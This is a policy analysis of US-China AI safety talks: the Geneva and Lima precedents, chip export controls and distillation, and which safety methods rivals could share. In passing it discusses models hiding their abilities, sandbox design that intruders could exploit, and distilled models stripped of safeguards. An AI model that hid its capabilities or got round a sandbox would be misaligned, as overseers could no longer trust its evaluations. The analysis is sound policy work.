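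On social stability, each government is wary of something the other does. Chinese regulators want to keep models from producing content that could stir up unrest. The June memorandum forbids American security agencies to develop or use AI to censor speech or to build in ideological bias, and people in Washington routinely cite Chinese content rules as an example of both. If a Chinese delegation proposed AI-made rumours as a shared risk, the Americans might agree to include fraud and deepfakes but would find it hard to include political speech. The breadth of the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", would cause the most trouble on this topic.

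### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

The leaders' remarks on 19 November look like a plain disagreement. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he objected because regulation might harm innovation. Xi repeated his call for coordination and human control. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) suggests that each leader had taken much the same position at the White House on 24 September.

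Trump and Xi were addressing different questions, though. According to EconoTimes, Trump made his remarks at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting, where the subject was global rules. Xi made his appeal in the meeting between the two presidents, according to Xinhua, and it concerned only China and the United States. Trump also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management and, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, called for cooperation on it.

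The two governments disagree about who should write the rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. In Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. A dialogue can avoid this disagreement as long as it produces only bilateral measures. The disagreement would return if, for example, China wanted to take an agreed scale of AI risks to the United Nations.

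The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the presidents have gone well beyond their governments' 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence is one-sided, because Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only the general phrase about human control and does not mention military AI. Xi may have used the general phrase, and Bessent may have understood it, or preferred to interpret it, as a statement about military AI.

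The wording is also vague. Bessent did not define "major", so a government could keep the promise while letting a drone choose its own targets in a small raid. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the mission the day before.

Xi has been more consistent than Trump, and Chinese official media have supported him. Just before the May summit, People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and listed them with climate change as a challenge for both countries, according to AI Safety in China. But statements like these commit a government to little, since Xi can ask for coordination without saying what China would give up for it, and Trump can reject global rules and leave open which bilateral ones he would accept.

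### What each government pays for and makes compulsory

Spending is a better guide to a government's fears than speeches, because money spent on one purpose cannot be spent on another. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the American testing centre, more than eight times its current $10 million. An administration that feared catastrophic misuse above all could easily close that gap, which is less than the price of one fighter aircraft. But the centre's budget understates the American effort, because AI companies pay for much of the testing themselves and the intelligence agencies' share is secret. China has no single comparable figure because several institutes divide the work.

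The American armed forces have moved much faster. In May, the Department of War signed agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 30 September, the day after the accord with the companies, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's work on drones (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By early December, the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for building it in an internal memo (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The memo came less than two weeks after Bessent described the agreement on human involvement.

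None of this breaks that agreement. A single command might supervise drones better than scattered units do, and American forces already have a rule on human control. The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Department of War. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, and a Senate committee has voted to write the requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "major". In the June memorandum, Trump also accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, which suggests that his administration saw the Chinese armed forces as part of the danger. China publishes much less about its own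 military plans, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for China.

Compulsory rules are a different matter, because the June executive order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Trump called the September accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by the 1 August deadline, but would not tell reporters whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

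The administration has been more willing to use compulsion against foreigners. In June it cut them off from Anthropic's strongest models. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. China's compulsory registration system has long emphasized political content. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposed adding tests for dangerous capabilities, which the existing requirements did not include.

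Judged only by what each government requires by law, Washington most fears that a rival will get American technology, and Beijing most fears disorder at home. Neither fear is among the concerns both sides would bring to a shared-concerns dialogue. This evidence is imperfect, because laws lag behind worries and the Trump administration dislikes regulating companies even when it is alarmed, as it was by Mythos. Still, a Chinese delegation that heard American officials call AI-made pathogens a grave threat could fairly ask why testing for them remains voluntary, and the Americans could ask why Chinese regulators have checked so carefully for political content.

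In talks, each government could explain which of its concerns have led to a rule, a budget or a test, and which have so far led only to statements. These explanations would give the other side a better idea of its priorities than another list of risks would.

### The narrowing capability gap

The two governments may be starting to fear the same risks because their countries' models are becoming similarly capable. On the benchmark scores that China Daily cited, the American lead shrank from about 15 percent in early 2026 to about 3 percent in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

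These percentages probably exaggerate the change. Suppose an American model scores 60 out of 100 on a test and a Chinese model scores 51, which is 15 percent lower. Later they score 95 and 92, a gap of about 3 percent. The Chinese model first failed 49 tasks to the American model's 40, or about a fifth more, but now fails eight to the American model's five, or 60 percent more. In percentage terms, the gap in scores has nearly closed, partly because neither model can score above 100, while the gap in failures has grown. A test that both models nearly ace is a poor measure of how they compare on the hardest tasks, which matter most for safety, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

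Time is a more useful measure here. If McGuire was right in May that China was eight months behind, and the gap has not grown, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, would be due about now. Chinese officials would then have to decide, as American officials and Anthropic did in the spring, whether to allow the sale of a model that can break into banks, or in China's case perhaps to let anyone download it.

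The two governments' fears could become more alike once Chinese companies also have models that can find serious software flaws. While only American companies had such models, an American warning about them could sound to Chinese officials like an excuse to keep China out. Once a laboratory in Shanghai or Hangzhou sees its own model find flaws in Chinese power companies' software, the officials have evidence from people they trust. They also become responsible for what the model does, since the first victims of a leak or an escape could be Chinese. A rule against releasing models above a certain level also binds both countries, rather than only the leader, once both can build them.

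Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in October that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American companies at every point. Their models can also be dangerous without being the best, since a gang may do more harm with a slightly weaker open-weight model than with a better closed one.

But a close race can also divide the two governments. When the lead is small, a few months' delay could lose it, so each side has more reason to suspect that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down. Having similar models would not reduce their differences over political speech either, because those come from their political systems. Near-equality also adds a danger from the other country's models, which the two governments are unlikely to describe in the same way. In the interview in which he praised the agreement on military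 AI, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could say much the same about the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. A shared-concerns agenda could cover criminals who use either country's models, but it would leave out what each government fears from the other.

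## Why the 2024 Geneva talks stalled and whether trade disputes can be kept out

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss only AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side complained about the other there too. The governments did not hold another official round on AI until September 2026. The new dialogue began during a trade negotiation, where such complaints are likely to come up, so its organizers need to know whether complaints stopped the first one.

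### Seven hours in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to bring their experts together when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The following April, their foreign ministers agreed to hold the first meeting. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

The White House then published *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own account, which Geopolitechs translated.

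| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, White House director for technology and national security; Seth Center, State Department envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, state planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
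| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy to bring benefits | The United Nations should lead on AI governance |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in 2023 |

Neither account gives a date for another meeting.

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The newspaper did not name the four, and their account reflects the American view of the talks.

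The Americans had also limited the conversation in advance. An official told reporters the day before that the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" and that American policies for protecting technology were not up for negotiation, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. China would have preferred to talk about developing AI cooperatively, according to a note quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024). The United States had therefore ruled out the subject China preferred and any negotiation over the technology policies China raised instead.

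China had other reasons to attend. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post that China expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions and wanted to look like a responsible power. With those aims, China could be fairly satisfied with a single meeting.

Nuclear weapons were probably one topic among several in Geneva. The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed preventing nightmares such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer, and the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. But when reporters asked whether this would be the priority in Geneva, an American official promised only a discussion of "the full range of risks". MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for Brookings that the meeting focused on military applications of AI, but neither government listed its defence ministry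 among the participants or mentioned military AI in its account. An unofficial meeting in Thailand the same month did take up autonomous weapons and nuclear command, an American participant told DefenseScoop (2024).

China's delegation included the country's main AI regulator and two technical ministries, so on paper it brought more of the bodies that deal with AI from day to day than the American one did. The usual account, given by MacCarthy and Schonander and by Singer, is that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. That fits the people in charge, since Yang ran a regional department while Chhabra and Center worked on technology, but it is too simple as a description of the delegations. Chhabra and Center were also policy officials, and the White House did not say whether the US Commerce Department's participants came from its new AI Safety Institute or from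 its export controls office.

The choice of delegation leaders was still a clue to what each government wanted. Geopolitechs inferred from the Chinese list that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much like climate talks, and that AI safety was secondary. A Project Syndicate commentary interpreted the choice of Chhabra and Center as a sign that Washington preferred to focus on concrete risks the government could manage directly.

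### Why no second round followed

The mismatch between the delegations cannot explain much of the two-year gap. If the wrong people met in May, the governments could have sent different ones in September. Delegations also follow instructions, so if China had sent engineers in Yang's place, they would presumably have made the same complaint about chips.

A better agenda might have helped more. Seven hours was little time to cover "the full range of risks", and the Americans emphasized loss of control, the risk their counterparts took least seriously. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders found it "a bit abstract" because they were less convinced that AI would soon match people at most mental work. Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that they were so uninterested. He thinks China trails at the frontier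 because it lacks computing power, not by choice. On either account, the Americans would have had a better chance with a narrower subject that already worried both sides. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed further work.

Export controls clearly soured the meeting, but they did not make agreement impossible. When Biden and Xi met in Lima six months later, Xi complained about the same controls in his opening remarks and Biden defended them. The two leaders still issued a statement on nuclear weapons that day.

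The change of administration accounts for most of the delay. Trump took office eight months after Geneva. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". He has a reason to blame his successors, but the dates support him. The official talks resumed only after Mythos had alarmed Trump's officials. Trump's return does not explain why Biden's team held no second round in the summer or autumn of 2024.

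A lack of urgency may explain that. Sullivan believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely wanted some form of cooperation but saw it as a long-term process. By May 2026 he thought their urgency had grown, and the White House had changed its mind too. This explanation fits the record better than the others, since the chip dispute and the distrust both remained when the talks resumed. If it is right, the new dialogue is most likely to lose momentum in a year when no new model has caused alarm, so setting a date for the next meeting would matter more than having a well-balanced delegation.

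### What the Lima statement binds anyone to do

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) described the AI part of the meeting as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue". By that account, the nuclear statement would be Geneva's main achievement.

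The timing makes this doubtful. Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun about six months or more before Geneva. The main obstacle was also nuclear policy rather than AI. China has long avoided formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In early 2024 it had about 500 warheads to America's 3,708, according to estimates cited by RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would separate China from a partner.

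In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked what had changed since China refused to sign a similar text after a conference in Seoul a couple of months earlier. Sullivan replied that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and now they did, and left the reporter to "fill in the gaps". The Geneva talks may have helped by giving the Americans another chance to ask for the agreement, but the decision probably came from much higher up than Yang's delegation.

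The statement has no legal force. The presidents did not sign a joint text, and each government described the agreement in its own readout. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both readouts. Both contain the sentence on nuclear weapons, but only the American one adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither readout defines human control or provides a way to check it.

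The statement also required little of the United States, which had set its own rule in a national security memorandum the month before, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers might be unable to agree on anything in this field, and he called the statement a place to start. He said he had no assurance that Trump would carry it out.

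The statement still has some political value, because an official in either country who proposed automating a launch decision would have to contradict what a president had said in public. In April 2025, the Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* suggested building on the statement with an official dialogue on military AI. The Trump administration did not visibly take up the subject with China until this year.

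Discussion of nuclear command may now move to another forum. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Russia's Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Any such dialogue would include Russia, whose opposition made the Lima wording harder for China to accept.

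### An AI dialogue run by trade negotiators

The two governments seemed at first to have swapped roles since Geneva. Quartz reported that in July China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks, and that its officials expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. Both governments eventually assigned the talks to their trade negotiators.

There are good reasons for this choice. Bessent and He Lifeng have far more authority than the department head and the special envoy who co-chaired the Geneva talks. They also have to keep meeting, because tariff deals expire and need renewing. They held their eighth round in New York, whereas the Geneva delegations left without setting a date to meet again.

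The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent was shaken by a meeting with the heads of America's largest banks about the banks' weaknesses, and then advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. Few senior officials in the administration have argued for that. Because He Lifeng oversees finance in China, the two men could discuss AI attacks on banks with some authority, and both have a strong interest in preventing them.

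The main argument against the arrangement is that Bessent and He also negotiate with each other over trade. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) put the tariff truce at the top of the agenda in New York. Washington was also pressing for rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for cars and advanced semiconductors. On an earlier video call, Bessent had told He that he expected China to meet its commitments on rare earths and farm goods, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*. If Bessent urgently needs magnets and He wants more chips, a Chinese promise to test whether AI models could help with biological weapons becomes one more item to trade, and He has a reason to withhold it until he gets something in return.

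The two governments have already used technology controls in this way. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, by the May summit the United States had eased its limits on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November. The contributor calls this mutual de-escalation, which is less than a formal agreement, but it gives Chinese negotiators little reason to believe that chip controls are non-negotiable.

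A trade crisis could also stop the AI talks, since the same people would have to cancel the trade meeting and still attend the one on AI. The Geneva talks had no formal connection with trade, but RSIS still thought it impossible to fully separate AI talks from the general state of relations.

The new US-China Board of Trade appears to deal only with "non-sensitive goods", which leaves semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room", in the words of CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. This keeps disputes about chips out of talks on goods such as soybeans, but it may push those disputes into the AI dialogue, which has the same two leaders and a broad mandate to discuss "risks and benefits".

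Sharing leaders with the trade talks could even help keep trade disputes out of the AI sessions. AI was the only item on the agenda in Geneva, so a Chinese official with a complaint about chips had to raise it there or not at all. In New York, the chair of an AI session could refer the complaint to the trade session. This would work best if Bessent and He opened the round and then left the AI session to deputies with no power over tariffs or chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want a similar mix of senior officials and technical experts.

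### Chips, distillation and the American lead

Chip controls are the hardest dispute to keep out of the talks, because companies need chips to train and run AI models. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University, calls advanced chips a critical hardware foundation for AI and describes how closely people watched in May to see whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would join Trump's delegation. Huang was not on the first list but boarded the presidential aircraft when it refueled in Alaska.

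The American answer has been much the same under two presidents. In Lima, Sullivan defended a "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning tight controls on a small range of chips and chip-making machines with national-security uses, and Xi said this was not how a major country should behave. The Trump administration relaxed some of the controls and tightened others in November.

Distillation is the main American grievance. A developer distils a stronger model by asking it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In April, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing it. According to the Center for American Progress, officials repeated the charge after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its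 open-weight Kimi K3 model in July, and the administration issued a formal warning in September. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) dates the warning to 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks. Three security agencies signed it and named companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

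The accusation is partly commercial, that Chinese companies benefit from American research without paying for it, and partly about safety. In April the White House science office said that whoever copies a model this way deliberately strips out its security protections. Before the September round, China's state broadcaster asked the two sides to separate real security threats from technological competition, and here they could do so fairly easily. Experts in the AI dialogue could test whether distilled models still refuse dangerous requests, without asking who had copied whom. Trade negotiators would handle penalties and compensation. Chinese officials might still suspect that the tests were a way to gather evidence against their companies, so the experts should start with models whose origins nobody disputes.

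Bessent added a third difficulty in May, when he said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. If the talks depend on an American lead, they also depend on the measures that preserve it, chiefly the chip controls. Chinese officials would then have reason to see the dialogue as a way to keep China in second place permanently.

The Geneva talks are evidence against Bessent's claim, since the United States was also ahead in 2024 and got very little from them. The American lead may still have helped in a more limited way, by showing people a danger that had seemed abstract. American companies built Mythos first because they were ahead, and it alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing. But this would not mean that the leading country can dictate terms.

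The Center for American Progress warned before the September round that the delegations could easily spend all their time on distillation and export controls. The short public record of the New York talks does not show whether they did.

### Keeping chips out or putting them on the table

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls kept out of the dialogue. McGuire wants much tighter controls, which he thinks would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as Brookings quotes him. MacCarthy and Schonander take no side on the controls, but they insist that Washington should also not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. They reject a deal in which China would restrict its open-weight models in return for better chips.

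Singer says that the United States rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again. One problem with such a deal is that nobody could take the chips back once Nvidia had delivered them, whereas China could let its safety tests lapse a year later and the Americans might not find out. The chips would also help Chinese companies train the stronger models that the tests were supposed to make safe. A government that had received something for its safety work would also have a reason to delay the next piece. A columnist in Jewish World Review rejects any package deal too, and would count the talks a success if each side could see what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

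There is also a case for linkage. If the chip controls have failed, as Mallaby argues in The Wire China's summary of his view, Washington would lose little by relaxing some of them in return for a safety agreement. Linkage could also compensate the side that a safety measure hurts more. For example, a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models would mainly affect Chinese companies, and more chips would make it easier for them to keep such models closed. This is about as sensible as a chips-for-safety bargain could be, but China could still change its policy after the chips arrived.

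Chinese objections to keeping trade disputes out of the talks are partly about fairness. The United States would keep restricting Chinese AI while asking China to cooperate in the dialogue, roughly as McGuire recommends. After the Geneva talks, observers quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* complained that Washington's obsession with competition in AI was hindering cooperation. Leaving US restrictions off the agenda also leaves them in force, so a rule that looks neutral favours the United States.

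This is a fair complaint about the controls, but it gives China little reason to refuse less demanding kinds of cooperation. Learning to detect a model that is hiding its abilities would help a Chinese official whether or not Nvidia may sell to China. Recent events also suggest that the two governments can quarrel about technology and talk about AI in the same month. The New York talks went ahead twelve days after the distillation warning. The presidents met three days after the new chip limits and, by Bessent's account, still reached their agreement on military AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that Bessent told CNBC this had "nothing to do with competition".

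Statements like that one, or the one made in Lima, required neither government to give up much. Trade disputes will be harder to keep out when a measure would require one country to give up much more than the other, as a limit on open-weight models would. The governments could leave such measures until later and negotiate them in a separate forum, with trade officials present. Those who put the gravest security risks first would then have to accept some delay on the measures they care about most. This would set back the other two agendas much less, because governments rarely need compensation for exchanging test methods or stating common worries.

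### Whether talks would win concessions for China

American sceptics fear that China will use the talks to win concessions whatever the agenda. The Los Angeles Times describes the pattern that worries them: Beijing says it is behind and gets easier terms as a result. The newspaper cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. In both cases, Washington came to believe that the agreement had put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wants the administration to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations". Even inside Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, the newspaper found similar worries that China would use its weaker position to entangle American companies.

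Before Xi's visit, the conservative Heritage Foundation made the case at more length in *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026). The paper advises Trump to reject any agreement that weakens the chip controls, and doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would restrain China. Harding would judge the Washington summit by what China carries out, and cites slow purchases of American soybeans after the May summit as a reason for caution.

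Sullivan describes a similar suspicion among Chinese officials, who in his experience "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. This mutual suspicion makes a large bargain unlikely, but it gives both governments a reason to favor small steps that require no concessions in return.

The record of AI talks so far does not bear out the sceptics' main prediction. China raised export controls in Geneva and again in Lima, and the Biden administration conceded nothing on either occasion. The comparison with the World Trade Organization is also rather loose, since membership gave China lasting access to foreign markets, and a meeting about test methods offers nothing of that kind. (It could still leak useful technical knowledge, which is a different danger.)

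The sceptics have a better argument about the present arrangement. The Americans in Geneva had no authority to trade away chip controls and had said so in public. Bessent negotiates over tariffs, minerals and farm goods with the same man who leads the AI talks for China, and the US president has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", as Harding notes. A president willing to bargain over Taiwan's weapons might also bargain over Nvidia's best chips. Congress could reduce this danger by writing the most important controls into law, so that no negotiator could give them away. Harding mentions several bills to limit high-end chip sales.

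The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, so Bessent and He will soon have to negotiate over it again. They could protect the AI talks by announcing a date for the next round now and agreeing to hold it whether or not they extend the truce.

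## Whether experts can share safety methods without sharing capability

A government that refuses to trade chips for safety promises could still help a rival improve its models through a technical exchange. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also make the model better at ordinary work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which makes it much better at many tasks. Testers use the instruction to measure what a model can do, and developers have built it into some of their products. Explaining the technique to a rival before it became public would have improved the rival's models as well as its tests.

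In January 2025, RAND suggested that it might be safer for the United States to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting. That advice would rule out most of what MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan want the experts to do. But it may be too broad, because a technical exchange could cover anything from definitions of terms to the chemistry of nerve agents.

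### Four kinds of harm

Bucknall and Siddiqui worked with 20 other researchers, including Singer, to find out which safety subjects rivals can discuss without hurting themselves. They identified four dangers:

- Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, which makes it both better behaved and more useful.
- The work can help one side more than the other. The leading country has most to lose here, since its rival may use the results, or the access that comes with a joint project, to catch up.
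- Experts may have to reveal secrets that are not about AI at all. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a power grid, they need to know the grid's weak points, which is also what an attacker would want to know.
- A hostile partner may use the project as an opening. Someone helping to write shared testing software could hide a way into it, and someone with access to shared computers could use them for other purposes.

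The researchers then rated four areas in which cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. One is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The others are protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (which includes shared software and computers) and evaluations (tests of AI systems).

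| Area | Makes AI stronger everywhere | Strengthens the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

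Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification may suit rivals best, but they do not advise against cooperation in the other two areas. None of their risk ratings is higher than "moderate". They based these ratings on argument, not measurement, and did not weigh the risks against the benefits. They also published a year before Mythos, when knowing how to get a model to find software flaws was less useful, so their ratings for tests of hacking ability may now be too low.

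The ratings also average over very different kinds of evaluation, from testing whether a model gives biased answers to testing whether it can help make a nerve agent. Bucknall and colleagues say the danger of exposing secrets comes mainly from tests involving hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are also the tests that MacCarthy and Schonander most want the two governments to discuss.

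Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know, so experts will also learn less from them than from a new test. Countries can similarly limit what verification reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so the host knew in advance how much the visitors could see. It would be harder to limit what inspectors see in an AI data centre, since someone who came to count chips might also notice how the building's security works.

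### A glossary, a method and a list of questions

The same four dangers can help to sort the items that the two delegations might actually put on the table.

A shared glossary and a standard form for reporting test results would be close to harmless. A Chinese expert would learn almost nothing from the blank form that American institutes have not already published. The form would be useful because the two countries' officials do not always mean the same thing by a "chemical weapons test".

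The main danger with standards is that one side may write them to suit itself. Bucknall and colleagues note that both governments and companies have done this with international standards. American negotiators might want the form to record whether a model's weights are public, for instance, and the Chinese side might see this as an attempt to make its models look worse. That would be an ordinary diplomatic dispute that would not make either country's models stronger. A completed form is more sensitive because it may show exactly where a model's safeguards fail. The delegations could agree on the blank form first and decide later which completed ones to exchange.

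A method for evaluating models is partly safe to share. Suppose American testers want to know how well a model finds flaws in software. They plant 100 flaws in a program, and the model finds 10. They then give it better tools, let it try again after each failure and have a second copy check its work, and it finds 40. The testers could safely explain how they planted the flaws, how many times they repeated the test and why they report both numbers. If they also explained how they got from 10 to 40, they would be describing how to build a better hacking tool.

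The American experts could leave out the dangerous part of their method, but then the Chinese testers could not repeat the experiment. The Chinese testers might report that the same model finds only 15 flaws, and neither side would know whether the difference came from the model or from the testers' skill. The experts would have to accept some results they could not check, or give full explanations only on harmless subjects. Knight and Singer's rule, that experts should discuss how to look for a danger but withhold what they find, addresses most of this problem, but it does not fully address methods that are themselves dangerous.

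The United States should not share a detailed set of dangerous test questions with China. Good questions about making a pathogen focus on the steps where amateurs go wrong, and the answer key explains how to get those steps right. Even without the answers, the questions would show which steps American specialists consider hardest. Bucknall and colleagues point out that they would also give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

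Sharing the questions would spoil the test too. If a developer trained a model to refuse all 300 questions on a list, the model would pass but might still answer one that wasn't on the list. This could also happen by accident if the questions ended up in the model's training text.

The two countries may be able to use secret test questions without revealing them. One could put its questions, and the other its model, into a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations suggesting that such environments can keep test data private. But American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on who builds the computer, and each side would worry about hidden access. For now, it would be easier for each country to write its own questions, test its own models and report the results on the common form.

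Comparing sandboxes, as Sheehan suggests, carries less risk of sharing capability than most testing does. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model does not carry the same risks as evaluating the model directly. A stronger sandbox does not make the model inside it more capable. Experts should still discuss only general designs, because an intruder could use the exact layout of a company's sandbox to break in.

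### Locks for nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for sharing safety methods without sharing capability is the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons. The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

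By contrast, the United States refused to help China. The best account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997 and spent years trying to work with its Chinese counterparts, so his account is well informed but not neutral. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, where Chinese specialists asked for help with the locks. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

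In 1994 Hecker and colleagues told the Energy Department that China still seemed to rely on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. They had seen signs that the warheads lacked a basic protection built into American designs, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at a single point. They also thought Russia might have helped China with locks by then. If so, the American refusal to help delayed safer Chinese weapons and gave Russia the influence that came with helping.

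But work on nuclear safety sometimes also made weapons more powerful. When Hecker visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory in October 1994, Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out one that week without telling their guests. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard University, who found that this test helped China develop more advanced warheads and, later, missiles that carry several of them. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive. The test series made Chinese weapons both safer and more powerful, so any American help with the "safety" tests would have contributed to both.

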